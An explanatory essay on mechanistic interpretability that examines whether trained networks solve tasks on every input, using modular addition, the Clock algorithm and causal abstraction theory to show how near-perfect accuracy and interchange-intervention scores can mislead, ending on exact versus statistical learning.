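# Whether Trained Neural Networks Solve Their Tasks on Every Input, and What Mechanistic Explanations Lose If They Do Not

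## What does it mean for a neural network to solve a task?

A neural network is a chain of numerical functions called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next, and a training procedure adjusts the layers' parameters until the final outputs fit a set of examples. Anyone with access to the network can read the intermediate lists, which researchers call activations, but they are unlabelled. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a trained network does from its internals. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes this aim in terms borrowed from the philosophy of biology, as identifying the parts, how they act on one another, and how their organisation produces the behaviour.

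A typical result in the field has the form "this network implements that algorithm". It usually depends on the premise that the network gets the task right. An experimenter may mean only that the network scored well on a test, but a proof may need the right answer on every possible input. For a good network these two look almost the same, and they are easy to confuse.

### The task-solving assumption

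Formally, a task is a function T that assigns exactly one correct answer to every input in a stated set. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) write this as T: X → Y in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, where X is the set of inputs and Y is the set of possible answers. The domain of a claim about a network is the set of inputs the claim covers, which may be all of X or only part of it.

The networks at issue here do not output a single answer. They output a score, or logit, for every candidate in Y, and a standard function (softmax) turns the scores into probabilities p(y | x) that add up to one. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the top-scoring answer is also the most probable one. This answer is the argmax output. The task-solving assumption equates it with the correct answer everywhere in the domain:

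T(x) = argmax over y in Y of p(y | x), for every x in X.

Sutter and colleagues assume that a network solves its task on every input, as one of five premises of a theorem about which algorithms can be matched to a network. In their main text, they call this assumption reasonable because evaluating a network that performs the task incorrectly would be impractical. In the appendix, they add that a network which fails the task cannot match an algorithm which solves it. The first reason supports assuming good performance, but only the second requires correctness on every input. The small networks in one of their experiments reached an accuracy above 99%, which does not show that they were correct on every input.

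Addition modulo 113 shows the difference well because it is small enough to check completely. The task is to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. If a network gets exactly one of them wrong, its accuracy over all inputs is 99.992%. A random test of 1,000 sums would miss the error about 92% of the time, and the network would then score 100% even though the task-solving assumption is false.

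A researcher can also make the strict claim about a smaller domain, such as all pairs whose sum is below 113. The network must still be correct on every input in that domain, but the claim doesn't cover inputs outside it. The researcher has to define the domain before checking which inputs the network gets right, because if the domain could be defined as those inputs, every network would count as solving every task.

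One real network seems to meet the assumption in full. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network that underlies current language models, on 30% of the 12,769 pairs and tested it on all the others, about 8,940. Its average loss on the unseen pairs was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. The loss on a pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. If the network gives a wrong answer the highest probability, the correct one has a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that pair is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. A single such pair would have raised the average to about 8 × 10⁻⁵, more than three hundred times the reported value. The network therefore made no errors on the unseen pairs, and its accuracy on the training pairs had long since reached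 100%. The average loss can rule out errors here only because it was so small and the test covered every remaining pair.

### What the top answer leaves out

The assumption requires only that the correct answer be the most probable one. With 113 candidates, an answer can be the most probable with a probability barely above 1/113. A network that gave the correct answer this probability on every input would satisfy the assumption, but a program that sampled answers from the network's probabilities, as chatbots commonly do when they produce text, would be wrong about 99 times in 100. By contrast, the loss of Nanda and colleagues' network implies that sampling would produce an error on unseen pairs at most once in about four million draws, on average.

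Argmax discards the margin, which is the gap between the score of the correct answer and that of the best wrong answer. Two networks can have the same argmax output on every input but very different margins. When the margin is small, a rounding error or a small change to the activations can flip the answer. This matters a good deal to researchers who study networks by changing their activations.

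A smaller problem is that two answers can tie for the highest score. Argmax then does not pick out one of them, and the software has to choose by some convention. Sutter and colleagues address ties in a separate premise, about which answers a layer's activations can produce, by requiring the top answer to score strictly higher than every other answer. The task-solving assumption is clearest with the same requirement, that p(T(x) | x) > p(y | x) for every wrong answer y, which means the margin is positive on every input.

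### The Clock algorithm

The function T specifies the answer to 100 + 50, but not how to compute it. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure with named intermediate variables. Sutter and colleagues write it as a causal graph, with arrows from the inputs through the intermediate variables to the output. An algorithm for T must return T(x) whenever it runs undisturbed, and many different algorithms can do this for the same task.

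The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues reported in their transformers adds numbers by rotation. They called it Fourier multiplication, but it is more commonly called Clock, a name from *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023). That paper explains the algorithm with a clock face. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, because the angles add and a full turn brings the hand back to the same position.

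With 113 numbers on the dial, one step is 360/113, or about 3.19 degrees. The number 100 sits at 318.6 degrees and 50 at 159.3. Their sum is 477.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 117.9 degrees, the position of 37. The network can also place the numbers around the dial in a different order. For a whole number k, let w_k = 2πk/113 (in radians), and place the number a at the angle w_k·a. Counting through all 113 numbers then takes k turns of the dial, and addition still works.

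The first layer of the network, the embedding, turns a and b into the cosines and sines of their angles. Call the two angles A = w_k·a and B = w_k·b. The middle layers then combine the cosines and sines by the school identities for the sum of two angles:

cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B

Finally the network has to score all 113 candidates c. Each candidate has an angle of its own, C = w_k·c, and the score comes from one more identity:

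cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) · cos C + sin(A + B) · sin C

For a given candidate, cos C and sin C are constants, so this last step is a weighted sum, which the network's output matrices can compute. The angle A + B − C equals w_k(a+b−c), and its cosine reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when the angle is a whole number of turns. Since 113 is prime, this happens only for the correct candidate.

On paper, then, a single k is enough to solve the task on every input. The trouble is the margin. At k = 14 a candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The transformer therefore adds up the cosines for several values of k. At k = 35 the same wrong candidate scores −0.990, so the sum of the two leaves it far behind. A candidate off by 16 does well at both (0.994 and 0.961) but falls to −0.65 at k = 52. The main network of Nanda and colleagues used five values, 14, 35, 41,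 42 and 52, and four other training runs ended up with three or four values each, different from run to run. The score of a candidate is thus roughly

logit(c) ≈ sum over k of α_k cos(w_k(a+b−c)),

with a fitted weight α_k for each k.

Researchers test whether a network works through such steps by setting an internal value by hand and letting the rest of the computation run. The same can be done to the algorithm. If we run the Clock on 100 + 50 but replace the combined angle with the one for 3 + 4, it returns 7. If some group of the network's activations carries the combined angle, then copying those activations from a run on 3 + 4 into a run on 100 + 50 should make the network answer 7 too. The function T can't be used to make that prediction, since it has no combined angle to replace. Finding the angle in the activations would not be enough because, as Millière and Buckner explain, information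 may be present in a network without affecting its output.

### Domains that nobody can check in full

Modular addition is a convenient but unusual example. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) studies ordinary addition of two five-digit numbers, which has 10 billion possible questions and about 200,000 possible answers. The network was trained on 1.8 million of these questions, or 0.018%. Each answer has six digits and is correct only if all six are, so the error rate per digit understates the error rate per sum. If the network gave the correct digit a probability of 0.99 each time, sampling would produce a fully correct sum only about 94% of the time, even though the most probable digit was always correct.

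A model with near-perfect accuracy can still make many errors when a task has billions of possible inputs. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke and Neo (2024) report that most of their models exceed 99.999% accuracy on problems of 5 to 15 digits. Five-digit addition has ten billion possible questions, so a model with exactly 99.999% accuracy over the whole domain would get 100,000 sums wrong. A computer could check all ten billion, but fifteen-digit addition has 10³⁰ questions, which is too many to ever check.

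Language has no upper limit, because one can always make a sentence longer. It also usually lacks the function T. In one test sentence that interpretability researchers have used for years, John and Mary go to a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The expected next word is "Mary", and the task is called indirect object identification. English also allows "his", "the" or "Bill" there. "Mary" is the one correct answer because the researchers stipulated it, along with the sentence patterns that make up the domain. Sutter and colleagues also restrict Y to the first word-pieces of people's names. The network then only needs to rank the correct name above other names, so it may satisfy the assumption even if a different word would have come first over its full vocabulary. Any claim that a language model "solves" this task must therefore specify X and Y.

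### A wrong network and a wrong explanation

The task, the network, and the algorithm proposed to explain the network are three different things. The network makes an error when its output differs from the correct answer for the task. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network does, including its errors.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, is 79.7% accurate on indirect object identification, so it gets about one prompt in five wrong. Yet *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) gave one of the field's best-known explanations for this same network, in the form of a circuit. A circuit is a part of a network that, according to its discoverers, carries out a particular computation. This one consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information from one word position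 to another. To test it, the researchers knocked out everything else and measured how far the correct name's score exceeded the other name's. The average lead was 3.56 for the whole model, and the circuit's differed from that by 0.46, or 13%.

That gap is the paper's measure of faithfulness, and it does not require GPT-2 small to be right. A circuit that also reproduced the model's mistakes would explain the model better than one that corrected them, though it would perform the task worse. Because the measure compares two averages, large differences in opposite directions on individual prompts could cancel. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) supplies a second check on the same circuit, a KL divergence of 0.44. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, with zero meaning they are identical, and calculating it here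 does not involve the correct answer.

The Clock shows the reverse situation, in which the network makes no errors but the explanation does not fully capture its outputs. Nanda and colleagues found that their sum of cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Replacing the logits with this formula lowered the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the formula was better at addition than the network. Even though it is an improvement, this difference makes the explanation less faithful. Nanda and colleagues still have a good case for treating the remaining variance as noise, because removing the ten directions in the activations that carry the cosines and sines raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing uniformly among the 113 answers.

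Researchers disagree about how complete the explanation is. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which describes a related procedure for multiplication modulo 113, calls the addition algorithm fully reverse-engineered. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues had objected in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024) that the original analysis showed the inputs and outputs of one of the middle layers but not how the layer turns one into the other. They add that running a layer on every possible input, which is easy in this domain, provides no understanding of how it works. Similarly, checking all 12,769 sums settles whether the network solves the task, but not what algorithm it uses.

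Zhong and colleagues trained transformers to add modulo 59, some of them with a simplified attention mechanism that weights both inputs equally. In one network with this simplified attention, they isolated single circles of the embedding and compared the resulting logits with two formulas. The formula for the Clock explained about 75% of the variance in these logits, and the formula for a rival procedure, which they named the Pizza, explained about 99%. The Clock would therefore be the wrong explanation of that network even if the network computed all 3,481 sums correctly.

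## Where does the assumption enter the claim that a network implements an algorithm?

The claim that a network runs the Clock covers both whether it adds correctly and what it would do if someone changed its internal values, as in the test that copies the angle for 3 + 4 into a run on 100 + 50. Causal abstraction is a widely used way to make such claims exact. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the two give matching results under matching interventions. The task-solving assumption enters through the empty intervention, which changes nothing.

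Addition modulo 5 is small enough to work through in full, since there are only 25 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 4. One algorithm first computes the ordinary sum S = a + b, which lies between 0 and 8, and then returns the remainder after division by 5. For 3 + 4, S is 7 and the answer is 2.

### From activations to variables

To compare an algorithm with a network, we need to describe both in the same way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats both as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from the values of other variables. S is one of the variables in the algorithm, and each neuron is a variable in the network.

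The claim also needs a map from activations to the algorithm's variables. In a small network that Geiger, Harding and Icard built by hand, one neuron computes max(x₁ − x₂, 0) and another computes max(x₂ − x₁, 0). Their values are equal exactly when x₁ = x₂, so the map assigns the pair "same" if the values are equal and "different" otherwise. For addition modulo 5, the map would turn some group of activations into the value of S, a number from 0 to 8.

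The map also pairs up interventions. If a group of activations carries S, then setting those activations to values that the map reads as 7 is the counterpart of setting S to 7 in the algorithm. Suppose we do this during a run on 1 + 3. The algorithm would have returned 4, but with S set to 7 it returns 2, so the network must now answer 2 as well. In general, it must not matter whether we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and run the algorithm. With τ for the map between states and ω for the map between interventions, the condition is

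τ(Run(network under i)) = Run(algorithm under ω(i)), for every intervention i that ω covers.

Sutter and colleagues start from a strict version of this idea that Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern published in 2019. Every state of the algorithm must correspond to some state of the network, and each variable must have its own separate set of activations. Some activations may belong to no variable.

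In practice researchers try only values that real inputs can produce. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on one input, the base, and replace part of its activations with the corresponding activations from a run on a second input, the source. The modulo-5 example has 25 possible bases and 25 possible sources, so there are 625 interchange interventions on S.

### What the empty intervention requires

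Unlike Beckers and Halpern, Sutter and colleagues fix the maps for inputs and outputs. The input map is the identity, so the network and the algorithm receive the same x. The output map is argmax, so the network's top-scoring answer is compared directly with the algorithm's answer. Sutter and colleagues note in a footnote that the algorithm and the network must then have the same output for every x in X.

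The reasoning takes two lines. Under the empty intervention, the condition above becomes

f(x) = argmax over y in Y of p(y | x), for every x in X,

where f(x) is the answer that the undisturbed algorithm returns. If the algorithm solves the task, f(x) is T(x), and the line turns into the task-solving assumption. So a correct algorithm can be an exact abstraction of a network only if the network is correct on every input.

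The output map has to be fixed for this to work. Suppose the network answers 2 + 4 with 3 and gives 3 a probability of 0.61, a value no other pair produces. If we could choose the output map freely, we could read the list of probabilities for this pair as the answer 1. The error would then disappear from the analysis, although anyone who used the network would still get 3.

### Alignment maps and distributed alignment search

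Trained networks rarely store a variable in a few dedicated neurons. One example is a network trained on the hierarchical equality task, which presents two pairs of objects and asks whether the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Geiger and colleagues recount that researchers could not match groups of the network's neurons to the steps of the obvious algorithm. The researchers found a match after rotating the activation space so that each new coordinate combined the activations of many neurons.

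An alignment map φ generalises the rotation. It is an invertible function that converts a layer's activations into an equally long list of new coordinates, some of which the researcher assigns to S. To swap S, the researcher runs the network on the base and on the source, applies φ to the layer's activations from both runs, and replaces the base's S coordinates with the source's. The researcher then applies φ⁻¹ to convert the mixed list back into activations and runs the rest of the network on them.

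If we swap nothing, we apply φ and then φ⁻¹ to the same activations h. Since φ⁻¹(φ(h)) = h, the network gives the same answer it would have given without the map. This holds for any invertible alignment map φ, whether it is a rotation or a much more complicated function.

Researchers usually find φ by training it. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method of *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), freezes the network and adjusts φ by gradient descent to make the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's. The loss is the usual one, with the algorithm's answer in place of the correct one. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of new swaps on which the network's argmax output equals the algorithm's answer. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025)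 also uses this definition. In the original DAS experiments, the trained maps did at least as well as the best match found by brute-force search over groups of neurons, and one reached an IIA of 100%. The DAS paper acknowledges that exact abstraction is rare in practice and offers IIA as a graded substitute.

DAS checks only the final answers, so it mostly ignores how activations translate into values of S, as Sutter and colleagues point out. It also checks only the swaps that the researcher puts into the dataset. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) includes this restriction in its definition, under which an algorithm counts as a causal abstraction if the condition holds for every pair of inputs in a given dataset. Swapping an input's coordinates for its own changes nothing, so a dataset covers the empty intervention only if it pairs inputs with themselves or includes runs without a swap.

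### One wrong sum out of 25

Suppose the modulo-5 network answers 24 of the 25 pairs correctly but returns 3 for 2 + 4, where the correct answer is 1. Its accuracy is 96%.

The algorithm that computes S and takes the remainder is not an exact abstraction of this network. Without an intervention, the algorithm returns 1 on 2 + 4 and the network returns 3, and no alignment map can change those outputs. Every other algorithm that adds correctly, including a Clock with five positions on its dial, also fails to be an exact abstraction, because the mismatch is in the answers, not in the intermediate variables. A single error in a much larger domain has the same effect, as when a network that adds modulo 113 gets one of its 12,769 pairs wrong. Leaving 2 + 4 out of the domain would restore the agreement, but only by defining the domain as the inputs that the network gets right.

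An algorithm with the exception written in does agree with the network on all 25 pairs. It computes S, returns 3 if the inputs are 2 and 4 in that order, and otherwise returns the remainder. Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar case, a network that treats one pair of different objects as the same. They conclude that, strictly speaking, the network implements the algorithm with the exception and not the clean one. They add that the clean algorithm may still explain more, which is a question about networks that are mostly correct.

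The exception could instead be written into the computation of S. The algorithm would compute S as 8 rather than 6 and then take the remainder as usual, which again gives 3. The two versions return the same answer for every pair but differ under intervention. If we copy S from a run on 2 + 4 into a run on 0 + 0, the first version returns 1 and the second returns 3. Even so, Sutter and colleagues proved that an experiment on the network can't tell the two versions apart if the alignment maps are unrestricted.

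### The theorem

Their result has a precedent in philosophy. Geiger and colleagues recall that Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, used "triviality" arguments against simple accounts of what it takes for a physical system to run a computation. Those accounts required little more than a mapping from the system's states to the computation's, and such mappings are too easy to find. Philosophers have presumed that stricter requirements would avoid the problem. One such requirement, which is part of causal abstraction, is that causes and effects must also match.

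Theorem 1 of Sutter and colleagues says that under five assumptions, any algorithm for the task is an abstraction of any network, provided that φ may be any invertible function and that all interventions use values that real inputs can produce. The assumptions are:

1. The inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
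3. At every layer, and for every answer in Y, there are some activations that make this answer the strict winner.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, one neuron for each, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task on every input.

The first four assumptions are fairly mild. The first holds for texts of finite length and for digital images, since both are countable. Strictly, it fails for one of the tasks that Sutter and colleagues study, where each input consists of 16 real numbers, although a computer can represent only finitely many real numbers. In support of the second, they prove that a transformer with random real-valued weights maps different inputs to different activations with probability one. They also ran a small trained network on 1,280,000 random inputs, repeated this with ten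 random seeds, and found no two inputs with the same activations. The third can fail in a language model whose last layer is too narrow for every word to be the top prediction, but they cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

To prove the theorem, they build φ one layer at a time and show that three properties carry over from each layer to the next:

- The value of each variable assigned to the layer can be worked out from that variable's own coordinate.
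- If the rest of the network runs from the layer's activations, its argmax output is the answer that the algorithm returns under the same interventions.
- The spare coordinates still hold enough information to recover the values of all earlier variables.

The induction starts at the input, where no intervention has taken place. The first property holds there because the network and the algorithm receive the same x, and the third holds because there are no earlier variables. The second property here means that the undisturbed network and algorithm give the same answer to every input. Sutter and colleagues justify this by citing the fifth assumption, which they use nowhere else in the proof.

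For the next step, suppose that the properties hold up to some layer and that S belongs to the layer after it. The inputs and earlier interventions can produce only countably many different lists of activations at this layer, while each coordinate can take any real value, so φ can give every list its own value on every coordinate. A lookup table can then identify the list from any one coordinate and supply the value that S should have. Without an intervention at this layer, φ⁻¹ restores the original activations, and the network's answer matches the algorithm's because it already did one layer earlier.

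A swap combines the S coordinate of a source input with the remaining coordinates of a base input. Each coordinate shows which input it came from, so the combination determines which answer the algorithm would give. If base and source are different, no real input produces this combination, and φ⁻¹ can send it to any activations that are not yet in use. By the third assumption, some activations make the network give the required answer. Because the network is continuous, so do all the uncountably many points in a small region around them. The construction uses only countably many points, so an unused one is always available.

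In the modulo-5 example, φ⁻¹ would map the mixture of 1 + 3 and 3 + 4 to some activations for which the network happens to answer 2. This works however the network adds, as long as it has distinct activations for the 25 pairs and can produce each of the five answers, because φ can be chosen to supply the rest of the mapping. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. They also stress that the theorem does not guarantee anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

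### Agreement or correctness?

The proof uses the fifth assumption only to establish that the network and the algorithm give the same answer when nobody intervenes. That answer doesn't have to be correct. We could replace the assumption with the condition that f(x) equals the argmax output for every x, and the rest of the proof would stay the same.

The same point follows if we define T* as the function that returns the network's answer to each input, assuming there are no ties. Every network solves its own T*, so the theorem applies to every algorithm for T* if the other four assumptions hold. For the network with one error, T* is addition modulo 5 except that 2 + 4 gives 3. Both versions of the algorithm with the exception compute T*, so both are exact abstractions of the network under some alignment map. Even a network that gets all 25 pairs wrong has exact abstractions, namely algorithms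 that make the same 25 errors.

Agreement is also necessary, as the empty intervention showed. So if the first four assumptions hold and alignment maps are unrestricted, an algorithm abstracts a network exactly when the two compute the same function.

Sutter and colleagues defend the assumption in their appendix by arguing that a network that fails on some inputs cannot match an algorithm for the task. This follows from their footnote about outputs, but it only justifies requiring the network and the algorithm to agree. The network also has to be correct only because they consider algorithms that return the correct answer, T(x). Their abstract overstates the result when it claims that any network can be mapped to any algorithm, since the algorithm must give the same output as the network on every input. A great many algorithms meet that requirement, even for a network that makes no errors.

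### Perfect scores for networks that fail the task

The experiments in the same paper seem to contradict this defence. Sutter and colleagues report perfect alignments between a correct algorithm and networks that cannot do the task at all.

Sutter and colleagues studied indirect object identification in Pythia language models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The algorithm has a single intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the names follow the pattern ABBA, and the answer is Juana. If Juana gives it away, the pattern is ABAB and the answer is Kristi. An intervention keeps the names of the base but takes the pattern from the source. They trained φ, which was either a linear map or an invertible neural network, on a million interventions at the model's middle layer.

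Randomly initialised models of all four sizes reached an IIA of 100% when φ was the invertible neural network. After full training, only the two larger models had learned the task, but the algorithm could also be aligned with the two smaller ones, though less well than at random initialisation. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the activations of small models bunch together late in training, which would make it harder to extract the necessary information with φ.

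They also followed the largest model through its training. It began to learn the task around step 3,000, but an eight-layer φ gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Results were less uniform when they repeated part of the experiment with five differently seeded versions of this model. One version never learned the task. Another did, but they found no good alignment for it, which they attributed to poor training of φ.

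The hierarchical equality task gave similar results with a much smaller network. With linear maps, the IIA of trained networks dropped in the third layer, which had looked like evidence about where the network stores the intermediate variables. The drop disappeared when φ was an invertible neural network, and the most complex maps reached an IIA above 80% even on untrained networks.

The exception was an algorithm that copies the first object forward and does all the comparing in a final step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, about what guessing achieves on a yes-or-no question. When Sutter and colleagues trained φ on only 1,000 interventions instead of 1,280,000, it fitted more than 99% of those 1,000. They conclude that φ probably lacked the capacity for the complicated function that the proof describes. Training may therefore fail to find a map that exists in theory, so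 the high scores elsewhere are an empirical result about trained maps and do not follow from the theorem.

### How a wrong network can get a high IIA

An untrained language model does not solve indirect object identification, so by the argument above the algorithm cannot be an exact abstraction of the model. The 100% was measured on a sample of swaps, and how to interpret it depends on whether the sample included any runs without a swap.

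Sutter and colleagues allow the set of swapped variables to be empty in their general description of DAS, but the datasets they describe do not use this option. For the hierarchical equality algorithm with two intermediate variables, a third of the tests swap the first variable, a third swap the second, and a third swap both. Every test of the other two algorithms for that task also involves a swap. For indirect object identification, they describe a million interventions and mention no cases without one. They measure the network's ordinary accuracy but report it separately from the IIA. In another experiment, however, they train a network to follow a given algorithm, and a quarter of the examples have no intervention.

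Leaving out these cases makes a large difference because a swap can correct the network's error. Suppose that base and source both have the pattern ABBA. According to the algorithm, the swap changes nothing, so the right answer is still the base's own. A network that guesses between the two names would get about half of these bases wrong without the swap. But the swap does change the network's activations, because the coordinates for the pattern now come from a different sentence. φ⁻¹ can map the new combination to activations that produce the correct name, even for bases the network would otherwise get wrong.

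In the modulo-5 example, if a network meets the first four assumptions, the construction in the proof can make all 600 swaps between two different pairs give the result the correct algorithm predicts. The other 25 swaps copy a pair's coordinates onto themselves, so they give the predicted result only for pairs the network already got right.

| Network | Accuracy | Highest possible IIA on the 600 swaps between different pairs | Highest possible IIA on all 625 swaps |
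|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One error | 96% | 100% | 99.84% |
| All 25 pairs wrong | 0% | 100% | 96% |

A network that never adds correctly can thus reach a perfect IIA for a correct addition algorithm. Including the 25 self-swaps helps little because there are so few of them, and in a larger domain a random sample of swaps would hardly ever contain one. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect IIA for all variables indicates that all possible interventions have the same effect in the algorithm and in the network. This inference is safe only if the tests include the empty intervention on many inputs. The simplest remedy is to require accuracy separately, so that a high IIA cannot make up for low accuracy. If a network's IIA is far above its accuracy, φ is supplying some of the answers.

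### Unseen names and the choice of alignment map

In the main experiments, the training and test data for φ shared names but no sentences. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model with no names in common between training and testing. For the untrained model, they could no longer find an alignment, even with complex maps. For the fully trained model, the invertible neural network still gave a perfect IIA, and the linear map gave a reasonably high one. They write in their discussion that the learned map fails to generalise to new names, but according to their appendix this is true only of the untrained model.

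A likely explanation is that in an untrained model, φ must be fitted to the activations that produce each name separately, so it fails on names missing from its training data. A trained model that has learned the task can already carry a name from the beginning of a sentence to the end, so φ only has to select one of the two names. If this explanation is right, the test with new names measures how much of the task the network performs without φ. However, the result comes from one experiment on one task, and the theorem does not rule out a map that also handles new names.

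Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction alone is not enough to explain a network. Without an assumption about how networks encode information, causal abstraction is vacuous, because a sufficiently flexible φ can fit almost anything. They advise researchers to restrict φ to linear functions if they have reason to believe the network encodes the relevant variables linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to balance the accuracy of φ against its complexity, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do so. They also think generalisation to new data should play a crucial role.

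Some of their own results support restricting φ to linear maps. In the model with 410 million parameters, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance. They also trained small networks to follow one of two algorithms for the same logical task. In the networks trained on one of these algorithms, linear maps gave a nearly perfect IIA in the second layer for that algorithm and about 75% for the other. The difference almost disappeared when φ was an invertible neural network. Geiger and colleagues also wrote in 2025 that they knew of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable had a non-linear representation, so the restriction may exclude little in practice.

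Linear maps can also give misleading results. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes a model with an extra neuron that has no effect on its output. An alignment map can use a direction halfway between this neuron and one that does affect the output. A swap along that direction can then carry information from the idle neuron to the part of the model that determines the answer, although the model never uses that information. Something similar may have happened in the Pythia experiments, where the IIA of linear maps was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues take this to mean that even a linear map may "learn the task".

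## Why do networks with near-perfect test scores still fail on some inputs?

Training optimizes a network's average performance, which can be nearly perfect even if the network doesn't get every input right, as the task-solving assumption requires. If a pattern occurs in one training example out of a million, a network can get every input with that pattern wrong and its average score will barely change. A test set with the same mix of inputs will also rarely contain the pattern, so the test score stays near 100%.

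### Average error and exact learning

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, treat these as two different goals. Let e(x) be 1 if the network's argmax output on x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let ρ(x) be the probability that x turns up. Then

average error = sum over x of ρ(x) · e(x)

worst-case error = maximum over x of e(x)

Statistical learning, the approach behind current language models, aims for a small average error. Exact learning, a goal that Dana Angluin introduced in 1988, requires the worst-case error to be zero. The task-solving assumption is that trained networks meet this requirement. György and colleagues point out that exact learning amounts to doing well under every distribution of inputs. If a network gets even one input wrong, its average error is 100% under the distribution that puts all its weight on that input.

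To compare what the two goals require, they use linear classifiers, which are among the simplest functions a network can learn. The input is a list of d zeros and ones, and all 2^d lists are equally likely. The classifier has a weight for each position, adds up the weights of the positions that hold a 1, and adds a constant. It outputs 1 if the total is at least zero and 0 otherwise.

A learner needs relatively few examples to reach a small average error here. Suppose it sees n random examples and picks any linear classifier that fits them all. A standard theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the classifier's average error is at most on the order of d · log(n/δ)/n. About d² examples, up to logarithmic factors, bring the error below 1/d. The bound holds whichever linear classifier produced the labels. It also holds for any distribution of inputs, because an input that is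 rare in training is equally rare in the test.

Learning a classifier that is right on every input takes far more examples. Consider two classifiers, one that always answers 0 and one that answers 1 on the all-zeros list and 0 on everything else. Both are linear (the second has every weight equal to −1 and a constant of ½). They differ on a single input, so a learner can't tell which of them produced its data until that input appears. The probability that it appears among n examples is at most n/2^d. A learner therefore needs on the order of 2^d examples to identify the right classifier at least half the time. For d = 100, d² is 10,000 and 2^d is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A billion examples would include the all-zeros list with a probability of about 8 × 10⁻²².

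The problem also arises when both labels are common, unlike in the previous example, where the learner sees almost nothing but the label 0. György and colleagues show this with a second pair of functions. Both split the list into two halves, read each half as a binary number, and output yes if the left number is larger than the right one. If the numbers are equal, one function outputs yes and the other outputs no. Each function outputs yes on about half of all inputs, and both are linear, but they differ only on ties, which happen with probability 2^(−d/2). For d = 100, a learner needs about 10¹⁵ random examples to separate them. In general, if a random input distinguishes two functions with probability q, then with fewer than 1/(2q) examples every learner fails on at least one of them with probability at least one quarter.

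### What the bound leaves open

The theorem guarantees that the learner fails on one of the two functions, but it may make no errors on the other. For example, a learner that always counted ties as a yes would be exact whenever that was the right rule. The theorem is therefore consistent with the network of Nanda and colleagues, which learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the pairs and got all the others right. If the correct answer for one pair outside the training set had been different, the same training run would have produced the same network, which would have been wrong about that pair. The network was exact because the true answers followed the rule that its training happened to produce.

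The bound also assumes that examples are drawn at random. If someone who knows the rule chooses them, one pair of equal numbers is enough to show how to treat ties. György and colleagues prove that a maximum-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the examples on both sides, needs at most 2d + 2 well-chosen examples to learn any linear classifier on these inputs, or 202 when d = 100. They add that a neural network would probably do very badly with so few, and that the smallest sufficient set may be infeasible to compute for a powerful learner.

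György and colleagues also move from showing that some function is hard to learn toward showing that a specific function is hard for a specific network. An ordinary multilayer network has no built-in preference for one input position over another, or for one label over the other. If we swap the two halves of every input and flip every label, the rule that counts ties as a yes becomes the rule that counts them as a no. A sample without ties therefore doesn't favor either rule. They conclude that such a network needs on the order of 2^(d/2) uniformly random examples to learn the first rule exactly, and state that a similar result applies to transformers.

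The theory shows only that low average error doesn't guarantee that a network is always correct, even when the training data could in principle include every input. It doesn't predict that a particular network will make errors on a particular task, because real training data is seldom uniform and designers build preferences into their networks.

Training can even destroy an exact solution. György and colleagues describe an experiment by Van den Broeck (2023) in which a transformer started with weights that solved a logical reasoning problem exactly. Further training on instances of the same problem, with the usual next-token objective, could make the solution inexact. They suggest that the objective favours a different solution with large margins on the training examples, which may not be correct on every other input.

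### The Neural GPU and rare patterns

An early demonstration of such failures came from the Neural GPU, an architecture that seemed unusually good at learning exact procedures. Łukasz Kaiser and Ilya Sutskever introduced it in 2015. It repeats the same small set of local operations as many times as the input has symbols, so it can in principle run long multiplication on numbers of any size. At the time, it was the only neural network that had learned to multiply integers much longer than those in its training data.

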